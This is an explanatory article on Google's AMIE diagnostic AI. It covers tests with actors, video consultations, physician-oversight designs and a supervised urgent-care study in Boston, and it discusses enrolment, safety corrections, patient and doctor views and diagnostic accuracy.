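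That improvement may not all be due to AMIE, because the cardiologists were reviewing each case for the second time and no comparison group did so without AMIE's help. The later randomized trial did have a comparison group, and according to Nagda and colleagues, AMIE's help reduced clinically significant errors.

AMIE wrote treatment plans for 50 invented breast cancer patients, some of whom had already had a treatment that failed. Its plans were better than those of internal medicine trainees and oncology fellows, who are doctors in specialist training, but worse than those of fully qualified oncologists. This is one of the few AMIE studies in which doctors clearly did better than AMIE, and the one that compared it with the doctors who normally make the decision.

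Sevgi, Antaki and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology*, tested nine ophthalmologists in the UK, Germany and Switzerland on 100 written eye cases. A resident, a fellow and a consultant answered each case, saw AMIE's analysis and could then change their answers. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 83.0% of cases, and the doctors did so in 83.7% before seeing its analysis and about 87% afterwards. In the earlier study of hospital case reports, by contrast, clinicians with AMIE's help did worse than AMIE alone.

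Only the more senior doctors improved, with fellows rising from 78% to 86% and consultants from 83% to 87%, while residents slipped from 90% to 89%. Sevgi and colleagues suggest this is because residents see a wide range of eye problems every day, whereas senior doctors may benefit from help outside their own narrow field. AMIE's first diagnosis was right in only two of the four eye tumor cases. One doctor described a different risk: "when the AI feels inappropriate, I start to doubt my own judgement."

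Again, no group revised its answers without AMIE. Sevgi and colleagues also warn that busy doctors may write down only the next step and fill in the rest when they see a fuller plan, so a longer plan doesn't prove that AMIE changed their minds. Like AMIE's other tests on written cases, the specialist studies left out the patient interview.

### Live video consultations

Typing was the most obvious weakness of the first test. In August 2026, Nagda and colleagues replaced it with video calls, in which AMIE could hear and see the actor and answered in a synthetic voice.

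A spoken conversation leaves little time to work out each reply, so this version has three agents. The "talker" answers the patient quickly and looks only at the last five seconds of video. The "perception" agent analyzes a longer stretch and keeps notes, so a dry cough at the start of the call is still on record at the end. The "planner" updates the list of possible diagnoses and chooses what to ask or examine next. AMIE took an average of 2.6 seconds to start speaking in automated tests, compared with 21.4 seconds for an earlier prototype whose agents had to wait for each other.

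The planner can also include a physical examination. In one published scene, AMIE guides an actor playing a patient through a test for arm weakness. The patient holds both arms out, palms up, and closes their eyes. An arm that sinks or turns inward may point to a problem in the brain.

Fifteen actors played 100 scenarios three times each, once with AMIE by video, once with AMIE by text and once with one of ten US primary care physicians by video. Another 20 primary care physicians rated the consultations. This answers an objection to the first test, in which specialists had judged generalists. The scenarios also included some patients whose complaint had already cleared up, which the first test had almost entirely lacked. The main results were:

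| Measure | AMIE by video | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 91% | 77% |
| Correct diagnosis in the first three | 98% | 90% |
| Checklist points, overall | 83% | 68% |
| Checklist points, history-taking | 86% | 78% |
| Checklist points, observation and examination | 74% | 47% |

The difference for the first three diagnoses could be due to chance, but the other differences were statistically significant. Calls with AMIE and with the doctors both lasted roughly nine minutes. AMIE kept its lead in diagnosis when the doctors could talk to patients over a familiar kind of video call. That makes it less likely that typing was the main reason for its lead in 2024, though both AMIE and the doctors were different this time.

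The gap was widest in examination, but this result needs more cautious interpretation. AMIE had patients perform movements where doctors often asked about the symptom instead, perhaps because the doctors were used to examining people in person. A checklist that gives points for examination favors whoever does more of it, and Nagda and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether the extra maneuvers are worth the patient's time and effort.

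AMIE's diagnoses were about as accurate by text as by video, although it scored only 75% on the overall checklist by text. The scenarios didn't require seeing the patient, and a good question can often make up for a missed visual sign. Actors preferred video because they found it easier to use and felt better understood, but in interviews some favored text for sensitive subjects when other people might overhear.

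Google's accounts of rapport differ. Palepu and Schaekermann (2026), in *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, wrote that actors rated AMIE favorably for empathy and rapport compared with the doctors. In the study itself, the actors leaned towards the doctors for building rapport and partnership, though not significantly. The doctors had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show. They could use their voices but not eye contact or a smile, so the comparison probably still understated their ability to build rapport.

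AMIE also recognized visual signs much less reliably than its overall score suggests. In separate automated tests with short clips, it scored 88% on signs of pain but 24% on tremor, 29% on mood and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid involuntary movement of the eyes. During one acted consultation, a patient moved the left knee instead of the right and AMIE didn't notice. It can't interrupt a patient who is doing an examination wrongly, because it responds only after a pause in speech. Evaluators also noted silences that confused patients and some cases in which AMIE failed to mention warning signs.

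Nagda and colleagues say the system is not ready for use with patients. They included no skin conditions and had trouble recruiting older actors to play illnesses of old age. They consider tests with older patients an essential next step, especially those with several diseases, poor hearing or failing memory.

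## Preparing AMIE and the clinic for real patients

In December 2024, eleven months after the first AMIE preprint, Karthikesalingam and Natarajan announced that Google and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center (BIDMC), a teaching hospital in Boston, would test AMIE on real patients. AMIE would question patients before urgent care visits, and the researchers would ask patients and clinicians what they thought of it. A doctor would supervise and could step in at any time. Karthikesalingam and Natarajan compared this to how doctors in training talk to consenting patients while a senior doctor supervises.

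This was a smaller job than some that AMIE had done with actors. Every patient already had an appointment within days, so a doctor would decide on the treatment and could catch a missed diagnosis. But AMIE would still tell people what might be wrong with them, so the team had to decide who could take part, who would watch the chats, and when that person should end one.

### The version of AMIE in the clinic

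AMIE began the study on Gemini 2.5 Pro in "Thinking" mode, which lets the model reason in text before it answers. The decision to skip extra medical training is consistent with a result from the simulated study of treatment over three visits, in which a newer general model with a simple prompt beat the specially trained AMIE.

Brodeur and colleagues started from the program behind the version of AMIE that could examine photographs, although patients in the clinic could only type. Like earlier versions, AMIE kept private notes on the case throughout the chat, including possible diagnoses, missing information and a draft plan. The program had separate instructions for each of five phases:

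1. **Intake.** AMIE greets the patient and asks for basic details and the main complaint.
2. **History-taking.** It picks each question to fill a gap in its notes or to test a possible diagnosis, so there is no fixed script.
3. **Diagnostic validation.** It asks questions that could separate the remaining diagnoses. It then summarizes what it has understood and invites corrections.
4. **Assessment.** It presents possible diagnoses and next steps, with disclaimers, as things to discuss with the doctor.
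5. **Wrap-up.** It checks that the patient has understood and answers questions until the patient ends the chat. It can still revise its assessment.

With the coughing woman from the first section, AMIE might learn in the second phase that she takes a blood pressure drug. In the third, it might ask whether the cough began after she started the drug, and then repeat the dates back to her. AMIE had no access to medical records, so she was the person best placed to notice if it had the dates wrong.

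The team tested the instructions on AI-simulated patients and revised them with feedback from clinicians. It has not released the instructions or the code, partly because they depend on Google's internal systems and partly because of the risks of unsupervised medical use. Other hospitals therefore can't repeat the study with the same system.

After 50 chats, AMIE's replies had become slow because the research computers lacked capacity, so the team switched to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a faster model from the same family. Brodeur and colleagues expected the switch to reduce quality only minimally, which is plausible because the model had done well in the earlier simulations. However, the study's overall results combine two models.

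### Letting a doctor review the case afterwards

Google has tested two ways for doctors to oversee AMIE. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, AMIE interviewed patient actors without giving them individual medical advice, which the paper defined as a diagnosis or recommendation tailored to the patient. A doctor later reviewed the case and decided what to tell the patient. The paper calls this asynchronous oversight because the doctor doesn't have to be present during the chat. The paper appeared in July 2025, about three months into the clinic study.

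This version of AMIE ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash and had three agents. One talked to the patient. A "guardrail" agent checked each message before the patient saw it and could revise it up to three times to remove advice. The third agent drafted a message to the patient and wrote a SOAP note, a common format for medical notes. The letters stand for subjective (what the patient reports), objective (measurements and examination findings), assessment (what may be wrong) and plan.

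The reviewing doctor worked in a "clinician cockpit", which the team had designed with ten outpatient physicians. It showed the transcript, note and draft message side by side. The doctor could edit the note and message, then either send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation.

Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care physicians, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who often work under some physician supervision. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice as AMIE. Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, reviewed the cases without knowing whether AMIE or a clinician had done the interview. Nineteen more physicians then rated the results.

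| Measure | AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews without individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis in first place | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewing doctor accepted the message, edited or not | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

A language model graded the diagnoses, and the physicians rated the overall quality. AMIE also covered more of the warning signs on the examiners' lists (64.2%) than the two groups of clinicians did (40.0% and 51.7%).

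The comparison probably favors AMIE, because physicians normally explain what they think and what they will do next, and these physicians had no special training in holding back. One broke the rule by telling a pregnant patient with epilepsy "i will order blood work" before the reviewing doctor had approved it. The rule is also hard to apply. AMIE once suggested that a patient keep a more detailed log of their blood pressure, which some people would call advice. Three raters had earlier labeled 1,309 messages for medical advice, with 80% agreement.

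The results for the reviewing doctors are more worrying. Their edits improved the quality of AMIE's diagnoses in 6.7% of cases and reduced it in 21.7%. The raters approved of the doctors' final decision in only half of AMIE's cases, and often criticized their edits. Doctors and raters may have disagreed about what a good note looks like, so a bad rating doesn't necessarily mean that a patient would have been harmed.

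Reviewers consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up, according to the study's qualitative analysis. Omissions may be harder to catch. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and used its supposed absence to argue against an inflamed gallbladder. A doctor who read only the note would have found the argument reasonable, because the mistake was visible only in the transcript.

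Physicians spent about 40% less time reviewing one of AMIE's cases than a full consultation by text had taken in the first test with actors. But the doctors found the reviewing hard work, and AMIE's notes were much longer than the clinicians'. In interviews, the doctors also said they wanted easier ways to contact the patient directly or arrange more urgent care.

### Putting a doctor on the call

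In the clinic study, a physician instead supervised each chat live, joining the patient on a video call and watching through screen sharing. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* argues against using this kind of arrangement more widely, because the number of available doctors limits the number of chats. In Boston, each patient needed one physician for the chat and another clinician for the visit, so the setup could hardly save staff time overall.

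Brodeur and colleagues accepted that live supervision takes a lot of resources, but considered it especially important because AMIE gave possible diagnoses directly to patients. Live supervision also lets a doctor respond much faster. If the woman with the cough typed that she couldn't breathe, a doctor on the call could act immediately, whereas one who reviewed the chat later might not see her message for hours.

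Live supervision gives the doctor less control over what the patient reads than reviewing the case afterwards, when the patient receives no diagnosis until the doctor has approved it. In the clinic study, AMIE's messages went straight to the patient while the supervisor read them on the shared screen. The supervisor could correct a frightening or false statement within moments, but couldn't stop the patient from reading it.

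Seven internal medicine physicians from BIDMC took turns as AI supervisor. Their training included a safety plan for each of the four reasons to stop a chat:

- There was an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else.
- The chat with AMIE was causing the patient significant emotional distress.
- The supervisor saw a potential for clinical harm in the conversation.
- The patient asked to end the session.

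The team deliberately left supervisors to judge what counted as "potential for clinical harm." The phrase could cover a dangerous recommendation or a missed emergency, but two supervisors might reasonably disagree about whether vague advice qualified. Supervisors didn't have to stop the chat for smaller errors, which they could correct in a debrief with the patient on the same call, right after the chat. The number of safety stops therefore includes only problems that a supervisor considered serious enough to end a chat.

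Having a doctor on the call may also have affected how patients behaved. The supervisor's camera and microphone were off during the chat, but patients knew that someone was watching. Brodeur and colleagues think this probably discouraged patients from challenging AMIE with things they had read online. Such challenges can lead a language model to give less safe answers. Patients rated the chat only after the debrief. By then, a doctor had answered their concerns and corrected any errors the doctor had noticed, so a good rating may partly reflect the doctor's help.

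### Who could take part

The study took place at Healthcare Associates, BIDMC's primary care practice, which has about 40,000 patients, 56 attending physicians, 15 nurse practitioners and 110 residents (doctors still in specialist training). Participants had to be at least 18, already be patients of the practice and have an urgent care appointment, in person or remote, about a single complaint. They also needed an account on the practice's online portal, which the researchers used to send invitations.

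Several groups could not take part:

- **People who needed emergency care.** The clinic's triage staff, who judge how urgent a complaint is, had to rule this out first.
- **Pregnant patients.** The hospital's ethics board did not allow the study to include them.
- **People with mental health complaints.** Earlier simulated studies had not validated AMIE for psychiatric problems.
- **People without a laptop or desktop computer.** Live supervision depended on screen sharing, and the team did not accept phones for this.
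- **People whose medical record did not list English as their primary language.**

These rules made the study safer and easier to run, but they excluded some of the patients AMIE was most likely to struggle with. In the simulations for the *Nature* paper, its accuracy had fallen most with patients who had poor English. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that the computer requirement probably skewed the study towards younger participants.

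The rule about emergencies limits the conclusions most. Staff assessed the patients before their conversations with AMIE, so the study provides little evidence about whether AMIE would send someone with a heart attack to the emergency room. A chatbot that patients contact before anyone else would have to do this reliably.

### Registration and a ten-patient pilot

The hospital's ethics board approved the protocol, and the team registered the study on ClinicalTrials.gov, a US public register, as NCT06911398. Registration lets readers compare what researchers planned with what they later reported. The copy of the record in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting* differs from the preprint in several ways:

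| | Registration | Preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | Recruitment | Safety and feasibility, quality of the conversations, experiences of patients and PCPs |
| When to stop recruiting | At 100 to 200 patients, once new patients no longer added new diagnoses | At 200 consents or 100 complete chats, whichever came first |
| Review of medical records | Four weeks after the visit | Eight weeks after the visit |
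| What AMIE's output the patient and PCP would see | No "diagnostic and management plans" | The possible diagnoses, but not the separate management plan |

The longer wait before the review is an improvement, because it leaves more time for test results and specialist appointments. The difference in what people saw matters more. If "diagnostic plans" included AMIE's list of diagnoses, the original idea was to generate that list afterwards and keep it from everyone involved in the patient's care. In the study, AMIE gave patients its possible diagnoses, and PCPs could read them before making their own. This increased the possible harm from a bad answer, and it meant that the PCPs' diagnoses were not fully independent of AMIE's when the researchers compared them.

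Researchers can amend a registration, so these differences don't prove that the team departed from its approved protocol. The registration lists the outcomes that the preprint calls "pre-registered" among the things to investigate, not as the main outcome. A later copy of *AMIE's Clinical Conversational Abilities in an Urgent Care Setting* lists 100 participants and still classes the study as observational, which is odd because the study gave every participant a chat they would not otherwise have had.

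The team began with a pilot of ten patients and five attending physicians. It then paused recruitment as planned while BIDMC staff reviewed all the data, including the chat transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They made no changes to the protocol, and recruitment resumed.

The team had scheduled this pause in advance, so the review didn't depend on someone first noticing a problem. Ten patients can reveal problems that affect most chats, such as a confusing login, but a problem that affects one chat in ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing in any of the ten (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35).

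### One patient's path through the study

Suppose the woman with the cough is a patient at the practice and books an urgent care visit for Thursday. The triage staff decide she doesn't need emergency care. A research coordinator, who checks the appointments every day, sees that she is eligible and sends her an information sheet through the portal. It describes the risks and tells her that refusing won't affect her care. Someone from the team then phones her.

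She agrees and signs a consent form online. The team initially offered patients $25 for the chat and another $25 for an optional interview, but raised the payments to $50 partway through because recruitment was slow. Before the chat, she fills in a survey about her background, her confidence with medical forms and technology, her use of chatbots and her attitude to AI.

On Tuesday, she joins the video call on her laptop and shares her screen. The supervisor disappears from view and she starts typing. After asking its questions, AMIE might tell her that her cough could come from a viral infection, a side effect of her tablets, or pneumonia. If she asks what happens next, it might say that her doctor could listen to her chest or consider an X-ray. AMIE also writes a full management plan after the chat, but the researchers store it without showing it to her or her doctor.

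The supervisor then returns for the debrief and can, for instance, tell the patient when to seek emergency care if AMIE has not. Afterwards, the patient rates the conversation and again answers the questions about her attitude to AI.

Research staff email the transcript and an automatic summary to the PCP who will see her on Thursday. This takes time because AMIE runs separately from the hospital's record system, and a PCP may not get to read the transcript before the visit. The PCP may not be her regular one, and is never the physician who supervised her chat. If she sees a resident, only the resident receives the transcript, although an attending physician has to oversee the final plan. The team can't predict which attending that will be, because residents can consult several.

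At the visit, the PCP can examine her and look through her medical record, neither of which AMIE could do. The PCP then decides on tests and treatment as usual. Afterwards, the patient answers a last survey about the visit and her attitude to AI. The PCP reports whether they read the transcript and trusted it, and whether it helped, did harm or changed what they did.

Eight weeks later, three internists who have not seen AMIE's output read her medical record, including any new test results, scans and specialists' notes. They choose the most reasonable final diagnosis, which the researchers use to score AMIE's list. Other physicians rate AMIE's and the PCP's diagnoses and plans without being told whose they are.

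Google also receives her transcript for analysis, but only after a BIDMC team member has removed her name and other identifying details by hand. Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, checks the transcripts again before they leave the hospital. Rodman was also a visiting researcher at Google for part of the study.

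## What happened in the clinic: participation, safety and experience

Healthcare Associates scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study, and the analysis included 98 of them. Press reports on the *Lancet* version match the preprint by Brodeur and colleagues on most points. The main difference in the safety results is how often supervisors corrected AMIE or added to what it had told a patient. The preprint describes three cases, while Live Well News reports up to six.

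### From 1,452 visits to 98 patients

| Stage | Number | Losses before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent care visits scheduled | 1,452 | Patients who were not eligible or did not agree to take part |
| Patients who agreed by phone | 140 | 20 did not complete the consent form, and 6 completed it but missed the chat |
| Patients who began a session with AMIE | 114 | 7 had technical trouble or departed from the protocol, 5 ran into system failures, and 2 turned out to be ineligible |
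| Patients who completed the chat | 100 | 2 did not have their scheduled appointment |
| Patients in the analysis | 98 | |

The preprint reports a completion rate of 87.7%, or 100 of the 114 patients who began a chat. For a clinic estimating how many patients who agree by phone will complete a chat, 100 of 140, or 71%, is the more useful figure. Brodeur and colleagues also write that patients from about 10% of all urgent care visits enrolled in the study. That matches the 140 who agreed by phone, but the patients in the analysis account for only 6.7% of visits. The preprint's abstract leads with the 100 completed chats, while reports on the *Lancet* version use the 98 patients who also had their appointment.

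During the chat, two patients turned out to be ineligible, one for a reason related to pregnancy and the other because of a mental health problem. In both cases, the medical record listed a different reason for the visit from the one the patient wanted to discuss. A clinic that screens patients for AMIE by the reason given at booking should expect to miss some who are ineligible. In Boston, this happened with about one in 57 patients who began a session, and a physician was watching. Without a physician, AMIE would have had to recognize the problem and direct the patient to someone else.

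One of the two patients who finished the chat but not the appointment had booked a remote visit and was outside Massachusetts on the day, so a state law required the clinic to cancel. The other patient's symptoms had gone away. Both followed up with their PCP later, and their records showed no harm from the missed appointment. This is mildly reassuring about the risk that patients will skip the doctor after talking to a chatbot, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that the volunteers may have been unusually engaged in their own care.

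The participants were much younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients. About half (51%) were under 50, while more than half of all urgent care visits in the period were by people over 60. The groups were closer in sex and race. Women made up 68% of participants and 74% of all urgent care visits, and White patients made up 49% of participants and 52% of visits. The preprint treats these similarities as a sign that the results may generalize. This is doubtful for older patients, who, according to the supervisors, often needed long sessions because they typed slowly and had long medication lists and complicated histories to describe.

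The volunteers varied in how often they used AI chatbots. In the survey before the chat, 38% said they used one less than once a month or never, and 37% used one several times a week. About a quarter had already asked a chatbot about their own health. However, many were well suited to a typed interview on a laptop, since 55% felt extremely confident filling in medical forms by themselves and 46% gave themselves the highest scores for skill with technology.

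### Logins, slow replies and unread transcripts

Twelve of the 14 patients who began but did not finish had technical trouble or departed from the protocol. Much of the technical trouble came from the supervision arrangements. Patients had to log in with a username and password created for the study, give the video call permission to use their microphone, and share their screen. Some needed the supervisor to guide them through the setup. Once connected, they got used to the chat quickly, and the supervisor mostly watched.

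Without live supervision, AMIE would need no video call, which would remove some of these problems. But patients would also lose the doctor who helped them log in. Brodeur and colleagues think the study probably understates how many patients would face technical barriers, because it excluded people without a laptop or desktop computer.

The switch to Gemini 2.5 Flash solved the problem of slow replies, but it left only about 50 completed chats for each model.

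A more basic problem was that some PCPs had no chance to read the transcript or summary before the appointment, although the chat was meant to prepare the doctor as well as the patient. PCPs returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits and reported this problem in 16 of them. In the other 44 surveyed visits (73% of the 60), the PCP could use what AMIE had collected.

Because 38 of the 98 visits have no survey, the true share could be anywhere from 45%, if PCPs read the transcript before none of those 38, to 84%, if they read it before all of them. It may well be lower than 73%, because a PCP who never saw the transcript had little reason to fill in a survey about it.

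Some PCPs said the transcript arrived outside the time they normally set aside to prepare for clinic, so they reviewed the same patient more than once. For these doctors, AMIE as used in the study added a task. A connection to the hospital's record system would get transcripts to doctors faster than an email from research staff, but it wouldn't by itself solve this problem.

### No safety stops, but up to six corrections

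The supervisors did not end a single chat under the four safety criteria. However, the preprint describes three occasions on which a supervisor said something to the patient about the case, either during the chat or at the end:

- One supervisor asked further questions about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency. The patient did not have the condition.
- One explained when the patient should seek emergency care.
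- One corrected AMIE's statement that the date of the patient's surgery was in the future, when the operation had already taken place.

The wrong date may stem from Gemini 2.5 Pro's knowledge cutoff of January 2025, since the chats took place between April and November of that year. A model that uses the wrong current date could easily describe a recent operation as a future one. The patient would notice this error at once.

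The other two cases are more worrying because they concerned emergencies, and because patients cannot easily notice that a chatbot has left something out. Suppose AMIE tells the woman with the cough that she might have pneumonia but doesn't tell her to go to the emergency room if she becomes short of breath. A supervisor can add that warning in one sentence, but without it she might wait for Thursday's appointment while her breathing gets worse.

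According to Live Well News, the *Lancet* version reports that supervisors corrected or added to as many as six chats and noted one made-up statement, which may be the surgery date. The study had already ended when the preprint appeared, so the higher count probably reflects a broader definition or a second look at the supervisors' notes, not new chats. In *Google AMIE Passes Peer Review With Limits*, Yesil (2026) described "minor hallucinations and frequent needed addendums", but "frequent" seems too strong for six chats in about 100.

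Still, the corrections give a better idea than the stops of what might go wrong without a doctor on the call. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.6% to 8.5% for three in 100, and about 2% to 13% for six in 100. These figures include only the problems that supervisors noticed and chose to mention.

The absence of safety stops also leaves room for a real risk. If a proportion p of all such chats would lead to a stop, the chance of seeing none in 100 is:

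chance of no stops = (1 − p)^100

That chance falls to 5% when p is about 2.95%, so the study rules out rates above about 3% at the usual 95% confidence level. The true rate could be close to 3% or far lower. Dividing three by the number of chats gives approximately the same upper limit.

There is a case for counting all 114 sessions that began, because a chat that a supervisor stopped would not have counted as completed. Including them all lowers the limit to 2.6%, although some of those patients may have given up before AMIE asked them anything. For Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, with about 50 chats, the limit is nearly 6%.

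A rate of 3% would matter in practice because, over 1,452 urgent care visits, about 43 chats would be serious enough for a doctor to step in. Nothing in the study suggests the rate is that high, but the study is too small to rule it out.

Even the 3% limit applies only to patients like these, whom the clinic had screened for emergencies and a physician watched throughout. It also covers stops rather than harm, because supervisors could leave smaller errors for the debrief or miss an error altogether. The Hits Radio headline *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* leaves out this supervision, though the article mentions that doctors monitored the chats.

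Brodeur and colleagues note that other studies of medical chatbots have also reported few safety interventions. Those chatbots were closely supervised too. A physician had to rate every reply from Alan Health's chatbot Mo within 15 minutes, and staff monitored all the responses of Therabot, a therapy chatbot. The preprint also cites recent work suggesting that chatbots without human oversight may underestimate how urgent a problem is and handle mental health concerns unreliably. The Boston study excluded emergencies and mental health complaints.

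### What patients thought

The three surveys of patients' attitudes to AI used the General Attitudes towards AI Scale, which measures how useful people find AI and, separately, how much it concerns them. Patients found AI both more useful and less concerning after the chat (P < 0.001). Overall scores after the appointment did not differ significantly from those just after the chat (P = 0.86), so the improvement seems to have lasted at least a few days.

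The small P value makes chance an unlikely explanation for the shift, but it doesn't measure the shift's size or identify its cause. The second survey came after the debrief, so a comparison group that only talked with the physician might have shown how much of the change was due to AMIE. The analysis also left out patients who skipped any of the three surveys or never finished the chat, and some of them, such as anyone who tried and failed to share their screen, would probably have been less pleased.

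Paying patients may have attracted people with no special interest in AI, which would make the group more typical. But it may also have made them more patient with technical trouble and kinder in their ratings. Recruitment was slow even with payment, so unpaid patients may not sign up or finish at the same rate.

The supervisor's presence probably also helped patients finish, since it is awkward to abandon a chat while a doctor is waiting on the call. Being watched may have made some patients less frank, though the two patients whose real concerns made them ineligible still raised them.

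Patients also rated the conversation itself, using questionnaires from the earlier tests with actors. Most ratings were favorable, and fewer than 10% were unfavorable on any item of the British patient questionnaire. But two of its items did not get a favorable rating from most patients: whether they trusted AMIE to keep their information confidential, and whether it seemed honest and trustworthy. Many patients chose the neutral answer for these.

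Neutral answers are reasonable here because a patient can tell from a chat whether AMIE explains things clearly, but not who will read the transcript later. In this study, the patient's PCP could read it, and Google received a copy without identifying details. In interviews, some patients also raised data privacy and wanted clearer information about how the system used their data, a concern that better conversations alone would not settle.

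More than a fifth of patients gave no rating on each of four other items, including whether AMIE's treatment plan was appropriate and whether they would be willing to return. These items fit poorly with a chat meant to prepare them for a doctor's appointment.

Eight physicians also rated the conversations, with three assigned to each case, and were generally more positive than the patients. They gave a borderline rating to at most three of the 98 conversations on any item. Their few unfavorable ratings were for inadequate questions about family history (four cases), past illnesses (two) and medication (one). In 43 cases, they considered it acceptable that AMIE had left out family history.

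All eight physicians co-wrote the paper, and they had no doctors' interviews with the same patients to compare with AMIE's. Their ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether AMIE interviews patients better or worse than a doctor would, but they are more useful for finding gaps. One inadequate medication history in 98 is a low rate, but for the woman with the cough, that gap could mean missing the cause of her illness.

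Twenty patients gave interviews. Many had started out skeptical but came away impressed. Patients often described AMIE as empathetic and human-like, and they liked its plain language and detailed questions. They used the chat to organize their thoughts before a short appointment and felt less intimidated than they often did with clinicians. Campbell (2026) wrote in *What AI Gets Right In Medicine Is Giving Patients Time To Talk* that patients "never felt like they were being a burden", but 20 interviews with volunteers can't support a claim that strong.

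The patients also worried about how AMIE would cope with complex or high-risk problems, and thought it suitable for primary care questions but not for emergencies.

The interviews underrepresent some groups. Black patients made up 26% of participants but 15% of those interviewed, and 80% of the interviewees were women. The team had planned to interview everyone after their appointment, but so many dropped out that it later held interviews straight after the chat. Patients interviewed at that point could describe the conversation, but not whether it had affected their visit.

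### What the doctors thought

The PCPs' survey answers cover the 44 visits for which they returned a survey and had not reported missing the transcript. The preprint gives most of the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

| Question | Favorable, or yes | Neutral or undecided | Unfavorable, or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was AMIE helpful in preparing for the visit? | 33 | 7 | 4 |
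| Was preparing with AMIE harmless? | 30 | 13 | 1 |
| Did the PCP trust the information? | 28 | 14 | 1 |
| Might the chat have changed what the PCP did? | 25 | 11 | 8 |

One PCP did not answer the question on trust. The undecided group in the last row includes any PCPs who left that row's question blank. Live Well News reports the same figure for helpfulness, 33 of 44, from the *Lancet* version.

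Three quarters is a good result for visits in which the transcript arrived and the doctor answered the survey, but the same 33 visits are only about a third of the 98 analyzed. The study can't show whether AMIE helped in most visits, because too many surveys are missing and too many transcripts went unread.

In 25 visits, the PCP thought the chat had definitely or probably changed what they did. These answers are harder to interpret, because the change could have been a useful extra question or a test the patient didn't need. They do show that AMIE's output could affect care even though a doctor made every decision, so an error in the transcript could affect care too.

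The team interviewed the ten PCPs who had seen the most patients in the study. The PCPs said the visits had shifted from gathering facts to checking them, which left more time for advice and treatment. They also said patients arrived with a clear account of their problem and seemed less anxious. In their experience, patients who searched online by themselves tended to bring scattered information that did not fit their case.

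The PCPs compared AMIE's transcripts and summaries to the work of a third-year medical student, and said the summaries often had more detail than the clinic's standard intake notes. The comparison is praise for thoroughness, but a doctor checks a student's history before relying on it. If PCPs must also check AMIE's, the time saved may be modest.

Five of the seven AI supervisors also agreed to interviews. They had watched whole conversations rather than just reading the results, and they rated AMIE somewhat higher, describing it as a "resident-level tool". They found it thorough and said it asked sensible follow-up questions and could steer a rambling patient back to the important details. Its assessments generally matched their own.

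The supervisors also raised the most specific concerns about wider use. They were concerned about how accurately AMIE would judge urgent cases and about long lists of possible diagnoses for patients with complex problems. They thought it might reinforce the fears of people who already worry too much about their health. They were also concerned about anchoring, in which a doctor gives too much weight to a suggested diagnosis and looks less hard for alternatives. The preprint describes the safety concerns as hypothetical. The PCPs' reports of changed behavior make anchoring worth testing directly, for example by withholding AMIE's list of diagnoses from some doctors at random.

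Schaekermann announced the *Lancet* paper under a title suggesting that AI could improve relationships between patients and physicians. The interviews support this idea, as patients said the chat had made it easier to communicate with their doctor and had increased trust, and PCPs said they built rapport more quickly. But the ten PCPs interviewed were those with the most patients in the study, and nobody interviewed a similar group of patients who had gone to their appointments without AMIE. Patients willing to spend time preparing for a visit may get on better with their doctors anyway.

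## How AMIE's diagnoses and plans compared with the doctors'

Patients and PCPs mostly liked AMIE. To test its accuracy, Brodeur and colleagues checked its diagnoses against later medical records. They also had physicians compare its diagnoses and plans with those of the PCPs. AMIE listed the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. The reviewers saw little overall difference in quality, but they rated the PCPs' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE did not outperform the doctors in this study, although it had in most of the tests with actors.

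### Working out what each patient had

Three internists who co-wrote the study, Peter Brodeur, Jacob Koshy and Adam Rodman, chose each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record after eight weeks. They worked without AMIE's output, but Rodman was also responsible for checking the chat transcripts for personal details, and the transcripts contained AMIE's lists. He was blinded only if he read the records before the transcripts or didn't connect a chat with a record.

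A laboratory test, scan, heart tracing or similar investigation confirmed the diagnosis in 46 of the 98 cases. The other 52 diagnoses were presumptive, meaning that a clinician made them without such a test. Of these, 35 relied on the PCP's judgment alone, and a specialist was involved in the other 17. Hits Radio reported that AMIE's suggestions matched the "eventual confirmed diagnosis" in more than half of cases, but "confirmed" is too strong for the 52 presumptive diagnoses.

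Suppose the woman with the cough feels better after a week. Nobody orders an X-ray, and her record still contains the "viral infection" her PCP wrote down on Thursday. If AMIE also listed a viral infection, it is scored as correct, even if she really had a mild asthma flare.

The PCP may also have taken the diagnosis from AMIE's list in the transcript and entered it in the record, where the three internists would find it eight weeks later. AMIE would then get credit for matching its own suggestion. The systematic review *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes the same problem in a study of 102,059 virtual primary care visits. Clinicians in that study could see an AI system's list of diagnoses and chose one from it in 84.2% of visits. The review treats that figure as a measure of agreement, not of unbiased accuracy.

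The Boston figures are better than that, because the internists could use eight weeks of test results and specialists' notes. AMIE's suggestions can't change whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia, although they might influence whether anyone orders the X-ray. The 46 test-confirmed cases are therefore the best evidence of AMIE's accuracy. Another rough check would be a separate analysis of the 16 visits in which the PCP reported not having read the transcript, though those PCPs may still have heard AMIE's ideas from the patient, who had also seen the list.

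### How often AMIE listed the diagnosis

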